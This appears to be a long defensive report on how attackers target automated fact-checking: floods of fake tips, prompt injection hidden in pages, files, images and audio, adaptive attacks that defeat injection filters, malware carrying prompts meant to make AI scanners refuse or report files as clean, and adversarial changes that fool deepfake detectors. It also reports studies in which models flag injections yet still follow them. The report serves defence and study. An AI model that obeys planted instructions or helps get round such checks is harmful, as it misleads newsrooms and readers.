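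Research on chatbots gives fact-checkers a reason to publish. A data void lasts until a reliable source writes about the claim, and the Talarico accusation appeared in chatbot answers when there was little or no authoritative rebuttal for the chatbots to find. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, questions about widely debunked claims produced no citations of Pravda sites. In a small retest by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot also rejected two of NewsGuard's false stories and linked to fact-checks. Neither test proves that the debunkings caused these results, because famous falsehoods also get more coverage in ordinary news stories.

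Fact-checkers can decide case by case whether to publish a debunk. If a fake has no audience beyond the newsrooms that received it, a private record is probably enough, perhaps shared with other fact-checkers. The case for publishing is much stronger once people are sharing the fake or chatbots have begun to repeat it. Fact-checkers can also write about the campaign as a whole instead of giving each fabricated video its own article.

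### What changes when software reads the messages

Automated intake makes flooding less damaging, but the newsroom has to pay for the computing used to process the attacker's messages. Suppose a newsroom receives 20 genuine tips a day and an attacker adds 1,000 fabricated ones. At two minutes each, one person would need 34 hours to read them all. If software rejects 95% of the fabricated tips and keeps 95% of the genuine ones, staff receive 50 fabricated tips and 19 genuine ones. That is far more manageable, though 72% of the tips they receive are still fabricated.

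The attacker can respond by sending more fabricated messages. If they send 10,000, the same filter lets 500 through, and junk makes up 96% of the queue. The newsroom could tighten the filter to let only 50 through, but that will usually reject more genuine tips as well. If the stricter filter kept only 12 of the 20 genuine tips, the attacker would have cut the newsroom off from eight readers without deceiving anyone about a claim.

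Sorting messages before checking them can greatly reduce the cost. If an agent's full check costs $1, running it on all 1,020 messages in the first example costs $1,020 a day. If a simpler model sorts the messages for one cent each and the agent checks only the 69 that pass, the total is about $79 a day. These prices are invented, but the difference is why an open tip line shouldn't start a full investigation for every message. A flood of messages, unlike an attack that takes a website offline, can continue unnoticed until the newsroom reaches its spending limit and the tool stops checking real claims too.

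Grouping duplicates saves fact-checkers even more work. A thousand messages may contain only 20 different videos, each of which needs checking only once. Attackers can slightly alter each copy, just as they can reword a claim, so the software has to recognise near-duplicates as well as identical files.

Automation also creates problems that an inbox read by people doesn't have. If software gives priority to frequently reported claims, an attacker can move a fake to the top of the queue by sending it many times. Counting independent senders would be safer, although fake accounts can imitate those too. A tip line that automatically returns a verdict lets attackers test rewordings. An agent that opens every link in a message will read whatever the sender has put on the page, including instructions meant for the agent.

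## Hidden instructions in web pages and files

Prompt injection is text in a page, file or message that a language model follows as an instruction when it should treat it as data. It works because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. A fact-checking agent's software, for example, joins the developer's instructions, the claim and the retrieved pages into a single input. The software can label each part, and developers train models to respect the labels. But the labels are also just text, and a trained model usually respects them, not always. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, blame the problem on the lack of "a reliable mechanism to preserve the boundary between instructions and data".

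False evidence, such as a page with the wrong height for the Millau Viaduct, misleads the model about the facts. Another page might give every height correctly but include an instruction, in white text on a white background, for AI readers to mark the Eiffel Tower claim as supported. Checking that page's facts against other sources wouldn't help, because its statements about both structures are true. In principle, a model should be able to resist hidden instructions more easily than false evidence, because it needs to take facts from retrieved pages but never needs to follow their instructions.

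Attackers can also steer an agent without giving it instructions. In *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026) truthfully stated in a product listing that the product contained no "blizyester", a substance they had invented. An agent that looked up the word would find planted text linking it to dementia, and might then judge every product without the disclaimer less favourably. When a simulated search returned such text, Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro were vulnerable on most of the four kinds of listing tested. A filter that looks for instructions would miss this attack because the text contains none. An invented term in a social media post could lead a fact-checking agent to planted pages in the same way.

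### How an instruction reaches the agent

An attacker can hide the instruction in a comment in a web page's code, in the page's metadata, or in text too small or faint for people to read. The attacker doesn't have to own the site, because a reader's comment under a genuine article becomes part of the page that the agent retrieves.

A document that a reader submits is an easier route in one respect, because it doesn't have to rank in a search. A leaked 300-page report could contain an instruction in a footnote that no journalist reads before uploading the file. Images can also carry instructions, since many models read any text in them, including faint lettering in a corner. In a recording, the attacker could speak the instruction. Speech-recognition software would transcribe it, and the model would receive the speaker's words as text, just as it receives the newsroom's own.

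Converting a page into another format can remove the clues that an instruction was hidden. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 injections from real websites and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs when they received plain text, but in only 1.1% when they received the page's HTML source, which shows that the text is invisible to readers. Small models did worst, at 8% on plain text. Conversion to plain text also removes some injections, such as those in code comments, so an instruction that survives conversion is probably more dangerous than these averages suggest.

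### Wrong verdicts, leaks and unauthorised actions

An injection can change the verdict using only the agent's normal output. To leak confidential material, the agent must also have access to it and a way to send it out, such as email or opening a web address. Opening an address transmits it to the site's server, so an address containing a source's name would reveal that name to whoever runs the site.

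An agent can take an unauthorised action only if it has a tool that changes something, such as one that sends messages or publishes articles. An agent that could edit the newsroom's archive of fact-checks would be especially dangerous, because claim matching might then attach an altered verdict to every new post that repeats the claim.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 38,675 injections, most of them from pages that a working browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The collection gives a rough idea of what attackers want. About 43% of the injections are meant to trigger an unauthorised action, 34% to disrupt the agent's task, and 18% to steal data. Only 3% are aimed at misinformation, the category closest to changing a fact-checking tool's verdict. News sites and blogs make up almost a third of the pages, more than any other type.

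### Injections on the open web

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Among 1.2 billion addresses, they confirmed 12,075 prompt injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. They searched only for known English phrases and checked the matches by hand, so the true number is higher.

Few of these injections are meant to deceive the public. The study, which also draws on pages from two other sources, covers 15,387 injections, and more than half are meant to make an AI system produce rubbish, such as a string of random numbers. Thousands forbid the reuse of personal information or copyrighted text. Many site owners evidently want to keep AI companies from collecting their pages. Their instructions could still disrupt a fact-check, even though the owners have no interest in the claim being checked.

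One group of 540 pages, all on a single website, is much closer to evidence poisoning. Their text labels them the authoritative source on their subject and instructs models not to trust any other. The study found only 13 cases of data theft, compared with thousands in BrowseSafe++. This is probably partly because the researchers searched a public archive, which doesn't contain the emails and shared documents that a browser agent also reads.

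The number of malicious injections seems to be growing. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google found a 32% rise in such injections between November 2025 and February 2026 in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint, which ran its own search, found sophisticated coordinated campaigns. Google excluded social media, where fact-checkers find much of their material, from its scan and left it for a separate study.

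### SearchGEO: orders compared with lies

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, June 2026) uses a test called SearchGEO to compare hidden instructions directly with false evidence. The researchers gave agents 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced one or three of the top search results with their own material. An attack succeeded if the final answer recommended the attacker's product or service. The table gives the average for 13 models and the figure for the most vulnerable one.

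| What the attacker planted | Results replaced | Average success | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction in the page | 1 | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false statement in the page | 1 | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| False search snippet above a neutral page | 1 | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| Page from a fake institution | 1 | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three sources that agree | 3 | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Fake authority plus two sources citing it | 3 | 37.2% | 75.0% |

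A snippet is the short summary that a search engine shows under a result's title. An attacker can influence it through the page's own description, so that a false claim appears in the search results but not on the page itself, though this rarely misled models.

Hidden instructions worked in only 2 of 572 answers. With Gemini 3 Flash, they succeeded once in 44 attempts, while false statements hidden in the same places succeeded eight times. The three-source attacks had an advantage because they replaced more results, but even one page from a fake institution succeeded far more often than a hidden instruction.

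This is good evidence that models have learned to ignore crude commands. The overall attack success rate still ranged from zero on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% on Gemini 3 Flash. However, the agents were asked only for recommendations and could only search and answer, so the test didn't measure leaks or unauthorised actions. A determined attacker would also rewrite an instruction after it failed, which the researchers didn't do.

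### Malware written for an AI examiner

Hackers have already put text in files to disrupt the AI tools that examine them. In September 2026, the security company ESET described an attack on a target in Ukraine by UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group. According to ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026), the group's malicious script contained a comment asking for help building a nuclear weapon. The comment had no effect when the script ran, but it was meant to make an AI scanner refuse to continue before it reached the harmful code. ESET presents this as an attempt, and it's unclear whether the comment stopped any scanner.

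The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) describes earlier software packages, from June 2026, that used text about biological and nuclear weapons for the same purpose. ESET also mentions a package that contained instructions for AI scanners to report it as clean, and another that repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times to use up the amount of text a model can handle.

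All three tricks could work on a fact-checking agent. An order to report a file as clean is much like an order to mark a claim as supported. A refusal or an overloaded model would leave the claim without a verdict. Refusals are a realistic concern. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.1 whether pages contained injections, it refused to answer for 42% of the attacked pages and 18% of the clean ones in HTML form. A newsroom's software should therefore record a refusal as a failed check for a person to review, never as a lack of evidence.

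### Warnings and trained resistance

The easiest defence to add is a warning in the agent's instructions. Chen, Ren and colleagues tested one that told the agent to examine sources, compare them and look for signs of injection. The warning reduced the overall attack success rate from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax-M2.7. Since hidden instructions hardly ever worked on these models, nearly all the improvement must have come from better handling of false evidence. A warning is worth including, but the agent receives it in the same stream of text as the attack.

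Developers can instead train a model to rank instructions by source, with those from the developer and user above anything a tool returns. Davidson and colleagues saw signs of this training, as their planted text usually had less influence in a search result than in the user's message.

A model that recognises an injection may still follow it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested 15 models on the same pages, once asking them to classify the pages and once asking them to carry out a user's task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it also flagged the page as an attack in the classification test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about 20% of pages, compared with 2% for GPT-5.5.

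Two features of the test probably raised these figures. The agents were told to finish everything without asking for confirmation, and any visible step towards the injected goal counted as following it. Even so, asking a model whether it can spot injections is a poor way to tell whether it is safe to use.

### Filters

A filter examines each page before or while the agent reads it, and blocks the page if it finds an injection. BrowseSafe++ tests filters on pairs of pages that are identical except for the injection, so a filter can't score well by learning that attacked pages tend to cover certain topics. Each page comes in four views: HTML, simplified text, an accessibility tree (the outline that screen-reading software uses) and a screenshot.

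GPT-6 Astra was the best general-purpose model in all three text views, but it wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged only 4% to 5% but missed more attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard, a small filter the researchers trained on similar pairs, did better than either, though it still wrongly flagged 1.4% of clean pages in HTML and 7.4% in simplified text.

Filters don't carry over well from one view to another. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, caught 74% of attacks in its best single view but 88% when an alarm in any of the three text views counted as a detection. The gap can be much larger with images. GPT-5.4 nano's F1 score fell from 0.78 on its best text view to 0.38 on screenshots. A newsroom should test a filter on the format its agent reads.

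In about a quarter of the pairs, the injection shares no language with its page. Most of these are English instructions on a page in another language, and that mismatch could be a useful warning sign. The detection scores don't show whether a filter that works in English also works in Arabic or Russian, because they combine all languages and nearly 90% of all the injections include English.

False alarms matter because injections are so rare. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found, a million ordinary web pages would include about eight with an injection. A filter that wrongly flags 1.4% of clean pages would block about 14,000 clean pages in the same million. Fact-checkers probably encounter a higher proportion of hostile pages, but a blocked page may contain the evidence they need. An attacker could also make the filter block an accurate article by posting an obvious injection in its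 comments.

### Attackers who adapt

Most of the low success rates so far come from tests of fixed injections. To test a more persistent attacker, Chen, Zhang and colleagues built BrowseSafe-Adapt, which tries an injection on an agent, analyzes why it failed and rewrites it, up to 64 times. They ran it on 1,024 tasks. An attack counted as successful if at least one attempt achieved the attacker's goal, either by changing the agent's answer or by causing an effect outside the answer, such as a changed file or a sent message.

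| Agent | Original injection | After up to 64 attempts | Goal: change the answer | Goal: change something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with BrowseSafe-Guard | 1.4% | 84.2% | 91.3% | 66.7% |

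(The last two columns split the results after up to 64 attempts by goal.)

The BrowseSafe-Guard filter blocked almost 95% of the original injection pages, but it mostly just delayed the adaptive attacker. After eight attempts, the attack had succeeded on 60% of tasks with the filter and 79% without it. The filter also reduced the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 98% to 91%.

In the experiment, the attacking program could study the agent's run after each failure, which someone attacking a newsroom usually can't do. But if the newsroom uses a widely available model, the attacker can practice on a similar agent, as DECEIVE-AFC does.

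Training a filter against adaptive attacks seems to help a great deal. In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) let an attacking program repeatedly rewrite injections to get past their filter, then trained the filter on the ones that succeeded. They also prepared it for attacks on the filter itself, such as text that imitates the filter's output and labels the page harmless. When this fake output appeared in both the page's code and the screenshot, one version of the filter caught only 26% of the attacks in one benchmark without that preparation, and all of them with it.

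Cao and colleagues then tested WARD with an adaptive attack from another research group, on tasks such as answering questions and summarising documents. The attack succeeded on about 3% of samples against WARD, compared with 92% against the filters PromptArmor and PromptGuard and 46% against DataSentinel. In a separate test on web pages, with up to ten attempts per sample, attacks succeeded on no more than 6% of samples.

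These results are much better than BrowseSafe-Guard's, but the two studies used different attackers and measured success differently. A fair comparison would run the same 64-attempt search against both filters. WARD's creators have also published the model, so attackers can practise on it. Google's security team seems right to expect a long contest. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes injection as not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on".

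### Limiting what an agent can do

Another approach is to assume that some injections will succeed and limit what they can do. Under Meta's "rule of two", published in 2025, an agent working without human supervision should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside.

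A fact-checking agent always reads untrusted input, so it can have access to confidential files or a way to communicate outside the newsroom, but not both. A newsroom could use one agent to search the open web without access to its files, and another to read confidential documents without an internet connection. If the second agent finds a claim that needs a web search, a journalist can approve the query before it is sent. Web access has to count as outside communication even for an agent that cannot send email, because search queries and web addresses can contain confidential information.

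CaMeL, a design from Debenedetti and colleagues' *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), separates these powers within a single system. One language model reads the user's request but none of the retrieved pages, and writes a short program that lists the steps. A second model reads the pages but can't use any tools. It only fills in values the program needs, such as the height of a bridge. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and blocks any step that would send data somewhere the rules don't allow. An instruction on a page can't add a step, because the model that writes the steps never reads the page.

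This protection makes the agent less flexible. Good fact-checking often depends on following unexpected leads, as Caulfield's agent did when it identified the Xbox copies on the shelf in a photograph supposedly from 2004. A plan written before the agent has read anything can't easily allow for such leads.

Limits on permissions also cannot prevent a wrong verdict. A newsroom can block leaks by removing the system's ways of sending data out, and block unauthorised actions by removing the tools they require. But it needs the verdict, which has to depend on the content of untrusted pages. If CaMeL's second model follows a hidden instruction and returns a false height for the Millau Viaduct, the program will run as planned and still reach the wrong verdict.

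A system can still limit the damage by reading each page on its own and passing on only a few facts. An instruction on one page then can't affect how the model reads the others, so it does no more harm than a false statement would. STEEL showed the same pattern in the GPE experiments, resisting embedded instructions but not altered facts.

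## Fooling detectors of AI-made images, audio, video and text

A change too small for anyone to see can move a detector's score from almost certainly fake to almost certainly real, and ordinary handling of a file can distort the score nearly as much. Detectors analyze the file itself, so planted web pages don't affect them. Most are also immune to prompt injection because they don't treat text as instructions.

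### From a score to a decision

Most image detectors are neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples. They pick up faint traces that image generators leave, such as odd regularities between neighbouring pixels. The detector gives each image a score, say from 0 for real to 1 for fake. The newsroom or its supplier chooses a threshold, and the software flags any image that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real images.

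A detector's detection rate is the share of fakes it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of real files it flags. The chance that a file it passes is fake depends on both rates and on how common fakes are. Suppose a newsroom checks 1,000 files, of which 200 are fake. The detector normally flags 90% of the fakes and 5% of the real files. An attack then cuts its detection rate to 60%.

| | Before the attack | During the attack |
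|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged | 180 | 120 |
| Fakes passed | 20 | 80 |
| Real files flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Real files passed | 760 | 760 |
| Chance that a passed file is fake | 20 / 780 = 2.6% | 80 / 840 = 9.5% |
| Chance that a flagged file is fake | 180 / 220 = 82% | 120 / 160 = 75% |

Even the 9.5% figure may understate the risk. The detection rate would also fall from 90% to 60% if a third of the fakes had been altered in a way that always fooled the detector and the rest had not been altered at all. Passing the detector would then not help rule out a carefully altered fake, and those fakes probably matter most.

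Researchers often report a third number, the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real file. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector tends to rate real files as more likely to be fake than the actual fakes.

The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a detector can have a good AUC and still make bad decisions. In *VendorBench-100*, Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) tested 36 commercial, general-purpose and open-source models and found several that ranked images well but had poorly set default thresholds. Accuracy can mislead too. The test had 79 fake images and 21 real ones, so a program that called everything fake would score 79%. Commercial services typically did best, but with only 21 real images, a single false alarm changes the false-alarm rate by almost five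 percentage points.

### How an adversarial example works

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a classifier gets it wrong. Finding one is an optimisation problem. Let *x* be a fake image, *δ* the change, *f* the detector's score and *τ* the threshold. The attacker looks for

the smallest *δ* for which *f*(*x* + *δ*) < *τ*

Many attacks instead fix a limit *ε* on the change and push the score as low as possible within it:

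minimise *f*(*x* + *δ*), with no colour value changing by more than *ε*

Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, and a common limit is 8 steps, which is hard to see.

Such small changes work because there are so many of them. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose, as a simplification, that moving each number one step in the right direction lowers the detector's score by 0.000005. Changing all the numbers this way would lower it by about 0.75, enough to take a fake from 0.87 to 0.12.

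How an attacker works out which changes will fool the detector depends on their access to it. With white-box access, they calculate how each pixel affects the score and adjust the image in small steps. In a query-based attack, they send the detector many versions and keep the changes that lower the score. This usually takes hundreds or thousands of queries, according to *ARMOR++* (Korgialas, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Limiting the number of checks per account therefore makes the attack much harder. In a transfer attack, they first perfect the image on their own detector, as with reworded claims.

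In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) got half of the fake images past an early detector by changing just 1% of the pixels, each by the smallest step the file format allows. They had full access to the detector. One of their examples was the AI-made profile picture of Andrew Walz, a US congressional candidate invented by a 17-year-old student. The detector rated the picture 87% likely to be fake before an invisible change and 99% likely to be real afterwards.

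A transfer attack can succeed even when the attacker's own detector is worse than the target. In one experiment, researchers trained a detector with an AUC of 0.85, compared with the target's 0.96, and built adversarial images against it. The same images cut the target's AUC to 0.22.

Carlini and Farid also point out that a forger may not need an adversarial example. Any convincing face would have worked for the student. If a detector catches 90% of fakes, someone who keeps uploading different ones will need about ten attempts on average to get one through.

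### How often attacks transfer

Transfer attacks are the most realistic threat to a newsroom whose detector is private. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) describe the largest recent test of these attacks in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* They trained 60 detectors by combining six backbones (the network design a detector builds on), two kinds of pretraining (what the network learned before it was trained to spot fakes) and five sets of training images. They then altered 2,000 fake images to fool each detector and tested the altered images on all the others, which gave 3,540 pairs of source and target detectors.

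The two attacks were AutoAttack, which combines several standard methods, and CW-EOT, which searches for changes that survive slight rotation, shifting, resizing and noise. Attack success is the share of correctly flagged fakes that the target detector classified as real after the change.

| | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the detector used to build the attack | 99.8% | 100.0% |
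| Average success on another detector | 7.2% | 19.5% |
| Gain if both detectors share a backbone | 22.3 points | 13.5 points |
| Gain if they share pretraining | 9.4 points | 21.3 points |
| Gain if they share training images | 3.2 points | 19.0 points |
| Best result for each image, from any other detector | 91.9% | 90.0% |
| The same, leaving out closely related detectors | 29.7% | 62.6% |

The low averages hide the pairs of detectors for which attacks often succeed. If nine out of ten source detectors were useless to an attacker and attacks built on the tenth succeeded 70% of the time, the average would be 7%. An attacker who knew or guessed which public model a newsroom's detector was built on would start with a related source detector.

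In the last two rows, the attacker has many sources to choose from. Mamede and colleagues counted a success for each image if any of its altered versions fooled the target. The last row leaves out sources that shared the target's backbone or had trained on all of its fake images, but the success rate with both attacks available was still 64.5%. At that rate, a detector that normally caught 90% of fakes would catch about 32%.

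These figures are upper limits, because the attacker would have to know which of several dozen versions worked, and finding out requires enough access to run a few dozen checks on the target. The detectors were also fairly weak before the attack, with an average AUC of 0.75 on a mixture of fakes, so a good commercial product might resist better.

More elaborate attacks can succeed without any feedback from the target detector. The ARMOR++ program uses language models to choose and mix five kinds of change for each image. Korgialas and colleagues used it to build images against three detectors, then tested the finished images on two others. The attack succeeded against these two detectors 44.3% and 40.8% of the time on low-quality images, and 32.1% and 28.7% of the time on high-quality ones. Both had classified more than 97% of the images correctly before the attack.

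But all five detectors shared pretraining data and training images, which the 60-detector study found to increase transfer. The changes were also larger than usual. The successful low-quality images averaged about 0.69 on a common scale of visual similarity, where 1 means identical, so a careful viewer might notice something wrong.

*Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (Kim, Kim and Woo, 2026) describes an attack tested in a 2026 competition on detectors that other people had built. The attack optimised 1,002 fake faces against 12 detectors at once, changing no colour value by more than 2 steps out of 255. About 90% of the fakes evaded the organisers' detectors and 57.6% evaded those of other teams. These figures seem to include any fakes that the detectors would have missed without the attack, so they probably overstate its effect.

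An attacker can also alter the generator instead of the finished picture. Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues (2026), in *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors*, tested seven detectors from 2024 and 2025 on images that earlier researchers had made this way. The generator had learned to make pictures that fooled stand-in detectors, so the images contained no added noise to detect. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 81.9%, and three detectors did no better than guessing. One of these, FIRE, had scored 100% on its usual test, but that test used different images, so some of the drop may come from unfamiliar material.

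### Damage that nobody intends

Detectors also fail when nobody attacks them. Social networks compress and resize videos, and users crop them, add captions or stickers, or film them playing on a screen. These changes can erase the faint traces that a detector relies on. A new generator may also leave traces that the detector has not learned to recognize.

For *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues collected clips from TikTok, YouTube and three other platforms, with their captions, filters and compression intact. Detectors that reached 99% accuracy on FaceForensics++, a benchmark from 2019, scored 68.2% on real-world deepfakes. *LITE* (2026) also reports that performance drops markedly after social-media compression.

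Videos from new generators can be even harder to detect. *DF26* (2026) tested two leading video detectors on clips from generators they had not seen in training. One detector's AUC fell from 0.94 on an established benchmark to 0.50, which is no better than chance, and the other's fell from 0.92 to 0.63.

An earlier test, Deepfake-Eval-2024, used deepfakes that people shared on social media in 2024. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC on it, and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. Those systems are old now, but the newer results suggest that detectors still perform worse on real material than on laboratory material.

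This is partly because detectors can do well on a benchmark without learning much about forgery. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites research that attributes much of the apparent progress to shortcuts. For example, if a dataset stored its fakes in one format and its real images in another, a detector could get a high score by recognising the format.

Ordinary damage and deliberate attacks need different remedies. Developers can reduce failures from ordinary damage by training detectors on newer and messier material. Detectors that Yang and colleagues trained on their own collection were about 10% more accurate on other datasets. An attacker, however, can respond to each update with a new attack.

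A forger can compress a file on purpose to make detection harder. Carlini and Farid say that resizing, cropping or recompressing often lowers the detection rate by more than ten points. But cropping can also spoil an adversarial example. Kim and colleagues couldn't find changes, within their limit, that fooled detectors on both the whole image and a crop of the face. A newsroom therefore learns more from testing the earliest, least processed copy of a file, and comparing the detector's scores for the whole image and a crop can also help.

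### Recordings and text

The same methods can work on sound. An attacker can add very quiet noise to a synthetic voice, or play the recording through a loudspeaker and record it again on a phone. Re-recording adds echo and background noise and removes some high frequencies, which may hide the traces left by a voice generator. Messaging apps degrade the audio in a similar way when they compress a voice note.

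There is much less evidence on deliberate attacks against audio detectors than against image detectors. All the transfer rates above come from still images, mostly of faces, so they don't show how often an attack on an audio detector would succeed. Results on ordinary recordings, though, give little reason for confidence in audio detectors. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) reports that detectors' AUC fell by roughly 45% to 50% on some types of media in Deepfake-Eval-2024.

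Text detectors commonly measure how predictable the wording is, since language models tend to choose likely words. An attacker can ask another model to paraphrase the passage, which keeps the meaning but changes the word choices and sentence patterns that the detector measures. The attacker can repeat this until the detector's score falls below its threshold. Attackers can also swap in look-alike characters, which changes the text without visibly altering it. Short social media posts are hard to classify even without an attack, because they contain so few words.

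Text detectors are also less useful to fact-checkers than image detectors. If a photograph is AI-made, that is strong evidence that it doesn't show the event it is said to show. But knowing whether a person or an AI wrote a press release doesn't establish whether it is accurate. A newsroom that does use a text detector should submit the original text rather than a machine translation, which the detector could flag even if a person wrote the original.

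### When real material looks fake

A false alarm can do as much harm as a missed fake. If a detector flags a genuine video of a politician taking a bribe, the politician can cite the result to dismiss the video.

In October 2026, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The posters denied this, and Google updated the tool after the investigation. Full Fact calls the images "apparently real", which is suitably cautious because the posters had an interest in denying that they used AI. The detector looks for a watermark, a hidden signal in AI output, so its mistakes may have different causes from those of a detector that looks for traces of a generator. The case still shows that a newsroom can't rely on a detector alone, even one from a major company.

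A correct result can also mislead. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) examined a family photograph of Khanna, a member of the US Congress. The scene was real, but the photograph carried an AI watermark because someone had digitally altered parts of it to protect the family's privacy.

In *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) tested how often 12 detectors mistake real smartphone photographs for AI-made images. They ran 11 of the detectors on 9,115 photographs and the other, DIRE, on only 738 because it is much slower. The results depended heavily on the threshold for flagging an image. Several detectors flagged 11% of the photographs or fewer when the researchers set the threshold using images from an older kind of generator, but between 17% and 91% when they set it using modern AI images.

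Some of that increase has little to do with phones. Von Stryk and Keuper set each detector's threshold so that it would miss fakes and flag real images at the same rate. A detector that can barely tell real images from fakes will then flag nearly half of the real ones, whatever camera took them. The best of the 12 detectors had an AUC of only 0.62 on modern images. However, rates far above 50% suggest that something about the photographs themselves led detectors to flag them as fake.

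A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem. When thresholds were set to allow false alarms on 5% of real images, none of these detectors caught more than 13.5% of modern fakes. In the newsroom example, a detector that caught 13.5% would find 27 of the 200 fakes and miss 173. A file that passed would still have an 18.5% chance of being fake, barely below the 20% chance before the check. Commercial detectors may do much better. But the collection has almost no images from phones released since 2021, and those phones' heavier automatic processing could cause still more false alarms.

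An attacker can also cause a false alarm by making the same kind of change to a real image, so that its score rises above the threshold. Carlini and Farid found this harder. They had to alter just under 7% of the pixels to get half of the real images flagged as fake, but only 1% to get half of the fakes passed as real. Both changes were invisible.

Suppose a reverse attack raised the false-alarm rate in the newsroom example from 5% to 20%, while detection stayed at 90%. The detector would flag 160 real files along with 180 fakes, so 47% of its alarms would be wrong, up from 18%.

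The attacker has to circulate an altered copy and can't change the one the photographer holds, so asking for the original file is a good defence if the source is known and reachable. It helps less with footage from a war zone or an anonymous witness, where every available copy may have passed through strangers. People who want to discredit a real video may not need an adversarial example, because they can run the video through ten public detectors and publish a screenshot of one that labels it fake.

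### How well the defences work

Adversarial training adds correctly labelled attacked images to the training set so that the detector learns to resist them. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) tested it with five detectors and three attacks. The most varied training used examples from all three attacks and all five detectors. The table gives the share of attacked images that the detectors got wrong.

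| The attacker's detector and the images | Ordinary training | Most varied adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Same design, familiar dataset | 85.7% | 5.2% |
| Different design, familiar dataset | 68.7% | 6.2% |
| Same design, new dataset | 53.0% | 57.3% |
| Different design, new dataset | 55.8% | 57.0% |

The training worked very well on FaceForensics++, the dataset the detectors had learned from, but not at all on Celeb-DF-V2, which they had not seen. Both attacker and defender had trained on FaceForensics++, and only the attacked images came from Celeb-DF-V2, although Serrano and colleagues present this as a case where the two sides have different data. A further test would use an attacker with their own training data.

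The figures for the new dataset probably include some mistakes the detectors would have made without an attack, because the study counts every attacked image that a detector gets wrong. Their AUC on that dataset was only about 0.80 even before the attacks. Even so, the bottom rows are closer to a newsroom's situation, because most images it sees are unlike those in the training set. The training reduced accuracy on untouched images only slightly, so it's still worth having.

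Another problem, according to Shahjahan and colleagues, is that an attacker can also train a stand-in detector on attacked images and build new attacks against it. They instead had the detector measure finer statistics of the noise in an image. This raised the accuracy of the best of their seven detectors from 81.9% to 97.15% on the existing attack images. Nobody had designed those images to defeat the new statistics, so the improvement may not last.

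**Purification** is meant to remove the attacker's change before the image reaches the detector, for example by smoothing the image slightly. But the traces left by a generator are also faint, so smoothing may remove that evidence along with the attack. Attackers can also prepare for purification, as CW-EOT does for rotation and noise. Kim and colleagues included simulated compression in their attack so that the changes would survive real compression.

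Purification may also help reveal attacks, because a mild smoothing filter should change a detector's score more for an attacked image than for an untouched one. In tests with the best of six detectors, this difference separated attacked from clean images with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.98, depending on the attack. But the method failed when the images were compressed to a JPEG quality of about 70.

An earlier version of the alarm compared how eight detectors responded to cropping. It had an AUC of 0.98 in the laboratory, but compression set it off as well as attacks. On the competition's images, its false-alarm rate ranged from 6.7% for lightly compressed files to 87.2% for the most heavily compressed. Because messaging apps compress images, much of what a newsroom receives through them would trigger false alarms.

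Using several detectors together, known as an ensemble, can force an attacker to fool more than one, depending on how the software combines their scores. If it flags a file whenever either of two detectors does, a fake has to get past both, but false alarms increase. Two independent detectors that each flag 5% of real files would together flag 9.75%. If the software requires both to agree, false alarms fall, but an attacker has to fool only one of them.

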